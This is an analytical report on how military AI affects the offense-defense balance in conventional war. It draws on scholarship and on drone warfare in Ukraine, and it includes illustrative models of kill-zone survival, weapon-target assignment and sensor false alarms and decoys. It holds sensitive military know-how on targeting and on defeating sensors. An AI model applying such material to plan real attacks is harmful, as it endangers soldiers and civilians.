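# The offense-defense balance in conventional war when several states have advanced AI

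## What the offense-defense balance measures

Political scientists use the term "offense-defense balance" for how hard it is to take territory compared with holding it, given the weapons, terrain and methods available in a particular period or region. On the Western Front of the First World War, trenches and machine guns made conquest extremely difficult. In 1940, German armored columns supported by aircraft defeated France in six weeks. Artificial intelligence is relevant to the balance because it can improve weapon aiming, target detection and the control of uncrewed vehicles, and because several rival states are acquiring it at once. This report covers conventional wars, which states fight without nuclear weapons.

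Most later writers start from the definition in Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, under which offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, remarks that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he uses "offense dominant" for periods in which conquest is easier than usual. A shift toward offense in this sense means that conquest has become easier, but it can become much easier and still be harder than defense.

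### Putting a number on it

Jervis divided the subject into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces able to attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, a state does better to strike or to absorb the other's attack. The benefit of attacking first instead of second is now called first-strike advantage. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), proposed treating it as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, accept the proposal. The separation makes sense because two states whose air forces sit on open runways may each have a strong motive to shoot first, even if neither could occupy any of the other's land.

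Surprise is more valuable when conquest is easier. In Van Evera's example, a surprise attack reverses the ratio of forces between two states from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker needs 3:1 to conquer, the reversal matters little, because neither state could conquer the other before or after it. If 1.5:1 is enough, the state that attacked could have been conquered before the attack and can conquer the other state after it.

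The most common measure of the offense-defense balance is a ratio of investments. Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, gave the standard illustration in 1995. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that invests $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann instead divide the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed a difference between these definitions. Lynn-Jones's wording implies that the ratio is the same for wars of every size, so $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to the forces the defender has deployed, so the balance can change as armies grow.

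Both versions also assume that a state that spends enough is certain to win. Van Evera allows for luck by suggesting that we measure either the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest, or the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer and subjugate a state with comparable resources.

Garfinkel and Dafoe fit all of these into one notation. Call the attacker's investment A and the defender's D, and let F(A, D) stand for the success that the attacker can expect from that pair of investments. Economists call such a rule a contest success function. Success can mean square kilometers taken, the economic value of the land, or a plain yes or no. An analyst can then choose a level of success, find the smallest A that reaches it, and compute

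ratio for success = D / (smallest A that gives the chosen success).

Because D is the numerator, Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third, and a larger number means an easier attack. The analyst can also choose a ratio of investments and find the expected success at that ratio. If the ratio is one to one and success means conquest, this is Van Evera's probability. Suppose that an attacker who matches the defender's spending has a 10 percent chance of taking a province, and that tripling that spending raises the chance to 90 percent. Then "one third, for a 90 percent chance" and "10 percent, at equal spending" describe the same balance in two ways.

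Measuring the balance also requires deciding what counts as investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe list money, military capability and lost utility, meaning everything of value a state gives up by fighting, including lives. Money is the easiest to count. Lost utility is closer to what a government weighs when it decides whether to attack, but it is much harder to measure. The choice matters a good deal for machines that replace soldiers, because an attack with robots may cost as much as an attack with infantry but kill far fewer of the attacker's soldiers.

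Some critics doubt that anyone can measure the investment ratio. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes their alternative of counting more concrete things, such as the attackers lost for each defender or for each unit of territory taken. Wars yield such figures, though unreliable ones. They are only indirect evidence of how hard conquest is, because a badly led army can lose many men in conditions where a good one would have advanced.

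### Why a winning attack need not mean an offensive advantage

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar a defender spends. It differs from the balance of forces, which compares what two states have. Suppose that weapons and terrain put the offense-defense balance at 3:1, a strong advantage for the defense. If a poor state has spent $20 billion on defending itself, a rich neighbor needs $60 billion to conquer it. A neighbor that spends $80 billion on the invasion therefore wins, even though the balance favors defense.

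If both budgets stay the same but new weapons move the balance to 5:1, the same invasion would need $100 billion and would fail. If they move it to 1.5:1, $30 billion would be enough, and moderately wealthy states that had posed no danger to the poor country could overrun it. The poor country would still need $120 billion to conquer its rich neighbor, so the shift toward offense would not make the two countries equal.

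The result of a single war is therefore weak evidence about the balance unless one knows what each side put in. Blagden also points out that wars happen only when at least one side thinks the conditions are good enough to gamble on. Casualty figures exclude the attacks that governments considered but dropped because they expected them to fail.

Scholars also disagree about which factors belong in the exchange rate. Van Evera includes military technology and doctrine, geography, the social structure of states, and diplomacy, especially defensive alliances. Others include only technology. Blagden reports their argument that technology is the one factor common to every version of the theory, and that a longer list becomes a "kitchen-sink" of variables that no evidence could refute. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) reports a similar criticism of Van Evera, that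 if the balance includes everything that makes conquest feasible, the claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy is close to a tautology.

For a question about the effect of one technology, the narrow version is the better tool. One holds wealth, alliances and skill constant, changes the AI, and asks whether the price of conquest rises or falls. Geography has to stay in the picture, though, since the same missile has one effect on an army that is crossing a plain and another on a fleet that is crossing a strait. (The defense analyst Stephen Biddle would object to the exercise more broadly, because he thinks that tactics matter more than technology.)

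### Tactical, operational and strategic offense

Soldiers distinguish levels of war, and an advantage at one level can hurt the same side at another. A tactical offensive is an attack in a single engagement, such as an assault on a trench or a village. An operational offensive is a campaign of connected engagements over weeks or months that aims, for example, to get through a defended line and reach the roads and depots behind it. A strategic offensive is an attempt to take and hold another state's territory, and Van Evera uses "offense" only for this level.

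Germany's position after 1914 shows how far the levels can diverge. The German army overran most of Belgium and part of northern France in the opening weeks, then dug in. The strength of the tactical defense now protected the conqueror, and Britain and France had to attack to regain the land. Jervis generalizes that an aggressor may keep what he seized in an initial victory if soldiers can put up effective defenses quickly, but gets no such help from defenses that take years of peacetime construction. This matters for cheap, portable weapons, which an invader can bring with him and set up on captured ground.

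Equipment can also be tactically defensive while serving a strategic offensive. In *Swords and Shields*, an essay on autonomous weapons, Kallenborn mentions the automatic guns and interceptors that shoot down projectiles aimed at a ship or vehicle. An invading force can use these to protect its own ships and vehicles as it attacks.

Ratios also mean different things at different levels. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an old rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where it intends to break through. This ratio is local, so an army with no overall superiority can reach it in one sector by moving troops from others, if the enemy fails to notice or cannot respond in time. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 ratio is a different measure because it compares the two sides' total military investments.

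None of these levels concerns motive. Jervis cites the historian Steven Ross's example of the French government in 1799, which wanted only to protect the Republic and keep the earlier gains of the Revolution but concluded that it had to attack its neighbors to do so.

### The security dilemma

Much of the interest in the balance comes from the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. A line built only by Britain would give it a defensive advantage, while a line built only by Russia would give Russia an offensive one. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money to end up where they began. The author recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build. Jervis argues that the severity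 of the dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and on whether offense or defense has the advantage. At a balance of 3:1 in favor of defense, a state whose rival adds $300 million of forces able to attack can restore its own security with $100 million. If those new forces could attack as well, the rival would need about $33 million to answer them, and the sums would keep shrinking until the race stopped. At 1:1, each response has to be as large as the move that provoked it, so the race does not slow.

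### Levy's objection

The political scientist Jack Levy made the best-known case against the concept in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984). He found that authors had used the term to mean several different things: the ease of conquering territory, the characteristics of particular weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, and the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis that is plausible under one meaning may be false under another, or true by definition. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague and too broad to be useful in theoretical analysis.

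Recent writing on AI also uses the term in several senses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "offence-defence balance" for the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in general, and applies it to software vulnerabilities and biological threats, neither of which involves taking territory. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists stability, the extent of damage, vulnerability, coercion, difficulty, inconvenience and efficiency among the outcomes that the term can refer to. A claim in such sources that AI "favors offense" therefore does not establish that it favors offense in conventional war.

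The usual reply is to concede most of this and narrow the concept. Lynn-Jones, a defender of the theory, proposed that scholars stop looking for "the" balance and accept that there are several, which may differ between the world, a region and a pair of states. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise define a balance only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Once an author specifies these and the level of war, evidence can help determine the balance. Cogan and Panda take this approach in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, which examines how drones affect Taiwan's defense against China. They use four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, optimality (whether each side makes the best use of what it has) and force employment. They argue that drones can help the defender by increasing attrition, complicating the attacker's logistics and adding to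 the attacker's uncertainty before a war, provided Taiwan buys them cost-effectively, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine.

The reply seems sound, but it means that a finding about ground invasion does not carry over to missile strikes or blockades, which each need their own analysis. Specification also leaves some disputes about measurement unresolved. Lynn-Jones reports that critics fault even Glaser and Kaufmann's careful definition for mixing the balance with power and skill. But the heaviest criticism is of attempts to explain why wars begin. Comparing the cost of conquest before and after a change in technology is a much less demanding use of the concept. For AI in conventional war, the objective is to seize and hold territory, the actors are states that all have some access to the technology, and the level is strategic, with tactical and operational results as the evidence.

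### Which kinds of AI

"Military AI" is itself a loose term, and it covers at least four things that affect the balance by different routes.

*Target recognition and guidance* software identifies a vehicle or a person in sensor data and steers a weapon onto it. Its usefulness depends on how well it handles conditions unlike those in its training data. Kallenborn gives the example of a system that recognizes a tank in sunshine but may miss the same tank in fog, in snow or behind a tree. He thinks this unreliability tends to favor defenders, who can more easily shape the terrain where the attacker's machines must operate.

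*Autonomous vehicles* move by land, sea or air without a person steering, and carry sensors, supplies or weapons. Russia tried one ground vehicle, the Uran-9, in Syria. By Kallenborn's account, it struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away and could not use its sensors or weapons on the move. The Uran-9 was an early machine, so its failures are a poor guide to what current vehicles can do. Kallenborn's argument about cost is less dated. He argues that defensive weapons are likely to be cheaper than offensive ones because they need not travel and can be built for a battlefield their owner already knows. Driverless supply convoys, however, would help an advancing army, at least until they were attacked.

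*Command and planning aids* sift intelligence, propose targets and routes, and help coordinate units. They help attackers and defenders almost equally. An attacker can use them to find weak points in a defense, and a defender can use them to track the attacker's movements and prepare an ambush.

*General models* are large systems that write software, analyze data and answer questions across many fields. Their main effect in war may be indirect. They can speed up military research, which shortens the time between an idea and a weapon in service and changes how fast the other three kinds improve. So they matter as much to the AI lead, which is one state's margin over another in usable military AI at a given time, as to the balance itself.

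Kallenborn adds that autonomous weapons may benefit the offense by making wars easier to start, since they put fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk. Whether this affects the balance depends on whether the balance is measured in money or in lost utility. Conquest may cost as much money as before. The attacker loses less utility, but the defender can also withdraw soldiers from the front line, so the ratio between their losses could rise or fall.

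Blagden summarizes a rough rule that theorists used to judge new weapons before AI. Under this rule, technologies that promote mobility favor the offense, because attackers have to move, and technologies that promote firepower favor the defense, because defenders have to stop them. The rule has serious critics, and AI adds another problem. Better guidance increases firepower and autonomous vehicles increase mobility, often in the same machine, so one can't tell from the rule which side benefits without knowing how well moving forces fare against weapons that rarely miss.

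## Why the side that crosses open ground is exposed

T.X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel who does research at the National Defense University, argued in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021) that moving forces fare so badly against modern sensors and weapons that the advantage in land war between states is returning to the defender. He made the argument again in *Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense* (2025), almost three years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. By dominance he means a major advantage that lasts throughout a conflict, rather than the temporary gain of a well-timed attack. Where the defense dominates, an attacker either cannot seize territory or suffers exorbitant losses taking it. His claim is limited to the tactical level, and he still advises planners to seek the offensive in their campaigns and strategy.

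### From movement to a strike

To take territory, an army has to gather soldiers or machines in assembly areas, then send them across the space between the two sides, often over a bridge or through a pass where they must bunch together. Hammes exempts "strike missions" from his argument because an army can raid a depot or bombard a city without advancing its front line.

Movement increases a unit's signature, meaning the heat, motion, sound or radio signals by which a sensor can detect it. A tank under a net with its engine off has a small signature, but on a road it is hot and loud and trails dust, and a column of tanks also needs radios to stay together. In the 2025 article, Hammes lists satellite companies that photograph a chosen spot up to ten times a day or take radar images through cloud and darkness five times a day. Another company expected to locate a particular radio signal to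 within 3 kilometers every 20 minutes. That is far too imprecise for aiming a weapon, but a drone crew could use it to decide where to look.

AI shortens the time between detecting a unit and hitting it. Software can search satellite and drone images for vehicles, and Hammes expected in 2021 that AI-assisted command systems would help commanders interpret the results and direct missiles and drone swarms at the targets. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, describes a cycle of observing, deciding and acting that runs at machine speed. Some of this time was saved before AI. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, reports that howitzer batteries have halved the time they need for an unplanned fire mission and can answer enemy artillery within 30 seconds. He credits live drone video, and AI that picks out the targets in it could save more time.

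Shortening the delay between spotting a target and striking it endangers a moving unit much more than a dug-in one. In an invented example, a squad moving between patches of cover is visible for ten minutes on average, with the same chance of reaching cover in every minute. A strike that arrives 30 minutes after the squad is spotted will find it still in the open about 5 percent of the time. If the delay falls to 5 minutes, the figure rises to about 61 percent. A bunker will be in the same place an hour later, so a slow strike can hit it about as well as a fast one.

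### What a defender gains by staying still

Hammes gives the defender many advantages. Cameras, microphones and radio receivers on the ground emit no signals, so together with satellites and drones they let defenders watch an attack develop without revealing where they are. Defenders fight from prepared positions and need not emit a signal until they choose to fire. As remote-controlled and autonomous weapons mature, soldiers can stay far enough from their launchers to be safe even after a launch reveals the weapon's position. Hammes thinks a defender could meet each brigade-size attack with hundreds or even thousands of loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive on it. On a slide in the National Defense University's *The Changing Character of Warfare*, he asks whether a force can maneuver "with 1,000 hunters overhead."

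A defender who stays in one place can also use existing infrastructure. Fiber-optic cables carry orders without radio, so the enemy has no transmission to intercept or jam. The national power grid can run jammers and, if engineers make them practical, lasers and microwave weapons that shoot down drones. An attacker has to bring generators, so its power supply is limited to what trucks, ships or aircraft can carry. Hammes adds that the enemy could mistake a laser on a roof for an air-conditioning unit.

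Long-range weapons also let a defender concentrate fire without concentrating troops. Launchers many kilometers apart can hit the same column, while the column may have to pass through a chokepoint. Jack Watling, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, found the same thing in Ukraine, where troops in neighboring sectors can now fire across unit boundaries at a force that has concentrated against one sector (*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, 2025). An attacker who gathers three times the defender's local strength may therefore have to fight a much larger force than the local defenders. Ukrainian units also lay mines on the expected route while the attackers are still assembling.

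Some of these advantages are weaker than they look. A jammer with unlimited electricity still emits a strong signal, and Davis points out that the enemy can use that signal to aim at it. A defender needs drones to see far beyond its own trenches, and drone crews are hard to hide. Watling writes that reconnaissance crews expose themselves through their radio emissions and cannot move away quickly because they have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment. The pilots of first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers into the target through an onboard camera, have to stay put while flying, and the enemy can find even those who use fiber-optic cable. Emitting nothing until the moment of firing is a realistic aim for a buried sensor or a launcher in a shipping container, but much less so for the crews who now do most of the surveillance.

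The attacker still chooses the time and place. Hammes also considers weapons that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, which an attacker could set off before any of its own equipment comes within range. A defender can harden or disconnect some of its equipment in advance, and the attacker loses the benefit if the defender responds with a pulse of its own.

### A calculation for the crossing

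The danger of a crossing depends on the width of what soldiers in Ukraine call the kill zone, the belt on both sides of a front line in which anything that moves is likely to attract a strike. *The Kill Zone* (2026), by Rob Lee and Dmytro Putiata for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes its growth from a couple of kilometers to 15, 20 or more. In NSI's *The Changing Character of Warfare* (2025), a briefing on the Baltic states, Hammes used a range of 15 to 30 kilometers.

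A small model shows why the width matters so much. It is the author's own illustration, and its strike rates are assumptions, not measurements. Let W be the width of the zone in kilometers, v the attackers' speed in kilometers per hour, and r the number of lethal strikes per hour that each exposed soldier can expect. The crossing takes W/v hours. If one divides that time into many short intervals, the soldier has a small, equal chance of dying in each, and the chance of getting through all of them approaches

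survival = exp(−rW/v),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The table applies the formula to soldiers who walk at 5 kilometers per hour.

| Width of zone | Lethal strikes per soldier per hour | Hours in the open | Survival | Soldiers who must start for 30 to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 45 |
| 20 km | 0.2 | 4 | 45% | 67 |
| 20 km | 1 | 4 | 2% | about 1,640 |
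| 30 km | 1 | 6 | 0.25% | about 12,100 |

Over 20 kilometers, a fivefold rise in the strike rate cuts survival by a factor of about 25. Widening the zone by half then cuts it by another factor of seven. The last column is the closest measure of the offense-defense balance because it shows how much an attacker must commit to get a platoon across. That amount grows exponentially with the width of the zone, so a modest gain in the range of cheap drones can turn an attack with heavy losses into an impossible one.

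Speed also affects the chance of getting across. A vehicle that drives at 40 kilometers per hour crosses 20 kilometers in half an hour, and at one lethal strike per hour it has a 61 percent chance of arriving. Watling reports that Ukrainian assault units prefer wheeled carriers to tracked ones for this reason, where the ground allows. But vehicles are conspicuous and valuable targets. If they draw eight times as many lethal strikes per hour as a walking soldier, the gain from speed disappears. In a similar calculation, Davis finds that a single drone operator can send six drones, one after another, at an advancing American M1A2 tank before the tank's gun comes within range.

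In the model, the strike rate is constant, strikes are independent of one another, and the attacker does nothing to suppress the defender. These assumptions are all false in practice, and relaxing them mostly helps the attacker.

The rate of lethal strikes varies with distance from the front. According to Ukrainian figures that Watling reviewed, most kills by first-person-view drones happen within 3 kilometers on either side of the forward Ukrainian positions. If soldiers face one lethal strike per hour over only 6 of the 20 kilometers, and a tenth of that rate over the other 14, their chance of survival rises from 2 to 23 percent.

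Strikes also cluster, because a drone that finds one squad brings other drones to it while another squad walks by unseen. If half the squads escape notice and the other half face two lethal strikes per soldier per hour, the average rate is still one, but about half of the soldiers now arrive. Small groups that hide well can exploit this, and Russian infantry in Ukraine often infiltrate in groups of two to five.

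The formula also puts no limit on the defender's weapons, because it applies the same rate of fire to each soldier, however many cross. Watling observed that Ukrainian drone operators can see far more targets than they can hit. If the defenders could deliver only 100 lethal strikes an hour, they would kill 400 of the table's 1,640 soldiers during a four-hour crossing, and 1,240 would get across instead of 30. A defender with good sensors but without large stocks of weapons is therefore vulnerable to a mass attack.

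Suppression means temporarily stopping the enemy's sensors, weapons or operators from working so that one's own forces can move. An attacker who suppresses the defender for three of the four hours raises survival from 2 to 37 percent. Two Ukrainian commanders who prepare their assaults this way told Watling that they lost about 5 percent of the force in successful attacks on favorable terrain and 10 percent on unfavorable terrain, while losses reached up to 50 percent in failed assaults without such preparation. This is a small sample, and the commanders were describing their own methods. Even so, the lowest survival figures in the table are best read as applying to attackers who do not suppress the defender's drones.

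### Defenders also have to move

Even a defender who hardly moves, as in Hammes's account, needs food, ammunition and relief brought to the front and the wounded carried out. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) reports that rotations and evacuations in Ukraine, like tank assaults, have become increasingly deadly. Both armies have responded by moving less often. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine 2026* reports deployments of up to six months for units whose supply routes are under drone attack. Strikes on depots and transport often reach more than 200 kilometers behind the front, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *No Real Rear Area*.

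The crossing formula applies to these trips too. Suppose ten soldiers walk 10 kilometers to relieve ten others, who walk back the same way, and each faces 0.2 lethal strikes per hour. About a third of each group dies, or six or seven soldiers in total. If the defender rotates soldiers this way every month, about 40 die in half a year. Rotating them only once in six months would prevent most of these deaths but leave exhausted soldiers in the trenches.

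An attacker can exploit this need for movement. Ukrainian assault units first scout a Russian-held sector and strike the weapons and jammers that support it from the rear. They also scatter mines along the roads into the sector and patrol those roads with drones. Watling explains that they can succeed without stopping every trip if each rotation consumes at least as much as it brings in, because the garrison then shrinks with every attempt to replace its losses. The attackers can do all of this before any of their infantry enters the zone.

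Troops who stay still are also exposed if the enemy already knows their position. A soldier's account in War on the Rocks compares two positions a few hundred meters apart that faced the same Russian assault. Eight men entered the first, a trench, and were out of action in less than 24 hours. The next four lasted less than ten minutes. The second position, two holes in the undergrowth with three riflemen in each, held for ten days, with a drone bringing water and ammunition. Digging in helped the second group because the Russians had trouble finding them, so the defender's advantage depends on concealment as well as fortification.

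The drone crews behind such positions are also targets. Watling describes a systematic Russian effort to locate and kill Ukrainian drone pilots and to destroy radars, jammers and command posts. This effort pushes the surviving crews farther back, so their drones cover less of the zone. The attacker is thus working to lower r in the crossing formula before the crossing begins.

### The "mass effect"

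Davis, a US Army colonel, thinks the debate over offense and defense misses the main change. Armies need mass both to take an objective and to defend one, but on a battlefield full of cheap drones, massed troops attract the strikes that destroy them. Davis calls this the "mass effect" and regards it as a problem for both sides. He quotes Watling on the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh, from the Modern War Institute's *When Frozen Conflicts Turn Hot* (2022): "I don't think it's a defense-offense issue." Watling asked how a force could reach its objective still able to fight, and then how it could stay there without constant losses.

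Davis explains the mass effect with two older models of combat. Frederick Lanchester, writing during the First World War, studied forces that fire continuously at each other. He found that doubling the number of soldiers quadruples a force's power, while doubling the lethality of their weapons only doubles it, which favors concentration. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes studied ships that exchange salvos of missiles. He found that a weaker but dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger fleet of a few large ships if it struck effectively first. Davis treats drones as salvos, so forces should spread out at long range, as in Hughes's model, and then concentrate for the final assault, as in Lanchester's.

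Watling calls the space where forces have to stay spread out the "zone of contestation." Davis explains that neither side can find and hit the other there while staying out of reach itself. An attacking force crosses the zone in small groups and knocks out or suppresses the enemy's sensors and weapons. This creates what Davis calls a "zone of opportunity," in which the groups can come together, take the objective and scatter again. A review of Watling's *The Arms of the Future* describes the same sequence, in which attackers stay dispersed and hidden until they have created a chance to concentrate. The longer they remain massed, the more likely they are to lose their brief superiority. Davis warns that an infantry company may be "successful in the attack and then catastrophically unsuccessful" as the enemy picks off its parts.

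Defenders cannot crowd together either, so the attacker is not the only side exposed. The offense-defense balance may still shift, because a danger that both sides face can harm one more than the other.

### Which advantages the defender keeps

The most durable difference between the two sides is that the defender has more freedom to choose when and how it moves. Both spend hours in the kill zone, but an attacker has to bring enough force into the open to win at a particular place within the short time that suppression lasts. A defender can send up supplies in small loads and postpone many trips until fog or rain hampers the enemy's drones.

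Supply becomes harder for the attacker as an advance succeeds. Watling notes that a committed force is now under attack throughout its depth, from the leading troops to the trucks behind them. Close fighting uses up ammunition quickly, and the trucks are often easier to hit than the assault troops. The advance outruns its supplies and slows, which gives the defender time to form a new line. Whoever captures a position also has to supply it across the ground the assault just crossed.

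Fortification still gives the defender an advantage as long as the positions can be hidden. Dispersal favors the defender less than Hammes suggests, because attackers can also disperse until the last stage of an attack. Silence is the weakest of the advantages he lists, for the same reasons that apply to drone crews and jammers.

Watling's own evidence partly supports the asymmetry. He writes that Ukraine has benefited because Russia is on the offensive and has to overcome Ukraine's drones. But a senior Ukrainian drone officer told him that the Russians had the easier task because they set out only to kill, while the Ukrainians also had to keep their own people alive. The officer's remark fits a contest in which one army accepts losses that the other cannot sustain. That difference affects who wins, but it does not make crossing open ground less deadly.

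All these advantages go to whoever holds the ground, including an invader who has just seized it. Germany's trenches on captured land gave it a similar advantage after 1914. The attacker's exposure is therefore a reason to expect front lines to be hard to move once both sides have settled in. It is a much weaker guide to the opening days of a war, before the defenders are in place.

Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, a commentary on the wars in Ukraine and Iran, argues that drones can become dense enough to stop nearly all movement when a line stays fixed for years. If the attacker can choose among many routes, the defender cannot place tens of thousands of drones along each one in advance. Hammes also warns against applying the lessons of Ukraine everywhere. Most troops on both sides have twentieth-century equipment, and the line has large gaps because a Ukrainian company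 holds about 3 kilometers of front, three times what American doctrine prescribes.

Hammes treats Azerbaijan's victory over Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh as an exception to his case for the defense. He writes that the offense can remain dominant when the attacker has modern weapons and ideas and the defender relies on those of the last century. His case therefore depends on the defender also having the new sensors, drones and software, and enough of them to attack everything the sensors find.

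## Whether AI helps finders or hiders

Sensors endanger an army on open ground only if someone can distinguish its soldiers and vehicles from their surroundings. Writers on the subject call the side that searches the "finder" and the side that avoids detection the "hider". Attackers and defenders both search and hide, so an advantage for finders does not necessarily favor the defense.

### From sensor to weapon

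Targeting runs through four steps: collection, recognition, fusion and assignment.

Cameras, radars, microphones and radio receivers collect the raw data, and AI helps keep them working over enemy ground. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes drones that compare the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images to work out their position when the enemy jams satellite navigation. Software on the drone can also sort the data and send back only the useful part. But the software cannot recover what the sensor never recorded. Cloud hides the ground from cameras, and an enemy can dazzle a sensor or cut its data link. The experts Kunertova consulted listed blinding surveillance sensors among the most likely attacks on military AI.

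Recognition means deciding what an object is. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) explains that a trained model typically produces a score, and the system around it acts when the score crosses a threshold. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) says that machine learning finds items in a cluttered background better and much faster than people do, but is easy to fool. Models learn mostly from synthetic data or earlier wars, so they can fail when a vehicle or landscape is unfamiliar. Hiders can also cause errors on purpose. CIMSEC's *Hedge with Non-Kinetic Defense* proposes reflectors that distort a ship's size and shape in radar images, which would make an aircraft carrier hard to tell from its escorts.

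Fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of which objects exist, where they are and where they are heading. Computers sped this up well before today's AI. In Iraq in 2007, the US National Security Agency deployed Real Time Regional Gateway, a system that combined intercepted signals with satellite images, information from raids and reports from the ground. According to Grossman and Goldman, processing the data in Iraq itself cut the delay before troops received it from days or weeks to hours or minutes. Old reports are hard to combine because targets move. If a truck can drive at 30 kilometers per hour in any direction, it could be anywhere within an area of about 20 square kilometers five minutes after a sensor detects it. After half an hour, that area grows to about 700 square kilometers. A radar image and a radio fix taken 30 minutes apart may therefore come from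 one truck or from two.

Assignment matches weapons to targets. The blogger smu160, in *Missile Defense is NP-Complete*, gives the mathematics for interceptors, and the same formula works for drones sent against vehicles. Let V_j be the value of target j and p_ij the chance that weapon i destroys it. Let x_ij be 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it does not. The best assignment minimizes

expected surviving value = Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij),

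where the product is the chance that every weapon sent to target j misses. Suppose two drones each have a 50 percent chance of destroying whatever they attack, and the targets are a rocket launcher worth 10 and a truck worth 4. Sending both drones at the launcher leaves an expected value of 6.5, while sending one at each leaves 7, so both should go to the launcher. If the launcher has only a one-in-three chance of being real, its expected value drops to 3.3 and the commander does better to split the drones. Software can make this choice almost instantly, but it makes the wrong one if recognition or fusion has supplied the wrong odds.

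Jamming can still cut the operator's link to the drone on its final approach. Grossman and Goldman describe how Ukrainian operators get around this by handing control to a vision model while the drone is still outside the range of Russian jammers. The model follows a patch of pixels from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, but it follows a decoy as reliably as it follows a tank.

### False alarms and decoys

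Even an accurate recognizer produces many false targets when real ones are rare. Suppose that 50 military vehicles stand among 10,000 harmless objects, such as tractors, civilian trucks and wrecks, and that the recognizer catches 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless objects. It would flag about 48 military vehicles and 100 harmless objects, so about two flags in three would be wrong. A higher threshold for flagging an object would remove some of the false targets, but it would also miss more of the real vehicles.

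The list is still useful, because an analyst can check 148 objects instead of 10,050. An army could also skip the check and attack everything on the list. This would cost about $1,600 per real vehicle attacked with $500 drones, or about $3 million with $1 million missiles. Cheap weapons therefore make false alarms easier to afford, although many of the people killed by mistake would be civilians.

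A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. In the table, the second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and the system flags only objects that both sensors pick out. The table then adds 100 decoys that pass for real vehicles on either sensor.

| | Real vehicles flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
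| One sensor, no decoys | 48 | 100 | 0 | 32% |
| Two sensors, no decoys | 45 | 1 | 0 | 98% |
| One sensor, 100 decoys | 48 | 100 | 95 | 20% |
| Two sensors, 100 decoys | 45 | 1 | 90 | 33% |

The second sensor removes nearly all the accidental errors but hardly any of those caused by decoys, provided the decoys can fool both sensors. If they fool the camera 95 percent of the time but the heat sensor only 10 percent, about 10 of them get through and the share of real targets rises to about 81 percent. An inflatable tank that looks real but stays cold is therefore of little use against an enemy with both sensors.

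Small error rates matter more as the number of strikes grows. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, and that AI tools helped synthesize intelligence, prioritize targets and build strike packages. If 1 percent of those targets had been misidentified, more than 130 strikes would have hit the wrong thing.

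### Machines that plan deception

Hiders can use AI too. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2026) treat hiding versus finding as one of four contests that AI could change. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken. One reason is that AI systems they call "fog of war machines" could plan deception. Such a system would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate fake radio traffic, and sometimes reveal real units on purpose to add to the confusion. They advise the US military to look for ways to use AI for deception.

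ScienceBlog describes the planning as a constrained optimization problem that the software would solve continuously. The software would start from the positions of the real units, a stock of decoys and a model of the enemy's sensors. It would simulate what the enemy would detect under many plans, then choose the one that left the enemy's estimate least accurate while still letting the real units do their jobs.

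*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) introduced the term "fog of war machines", proposed building them, and explained how AI could make convincing fakes. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces fakes while another tries to identify them, and each improves in response to the other. The method is known for photographs of people who do not exist, but Geist and Blumenthal think it could also imitate the sensor signatures of important military targets. It could even produce signals that make no sense to analysts or software, like a picture that resembles a room but contains no recognizable object. Detectors of fakes need genuine examples for comparison, and a hider can spoil those by adding false features to its real radio traffic. Geist also co-wrote the RAND study, so the two works are better read as one line of argument than as two independent sources.

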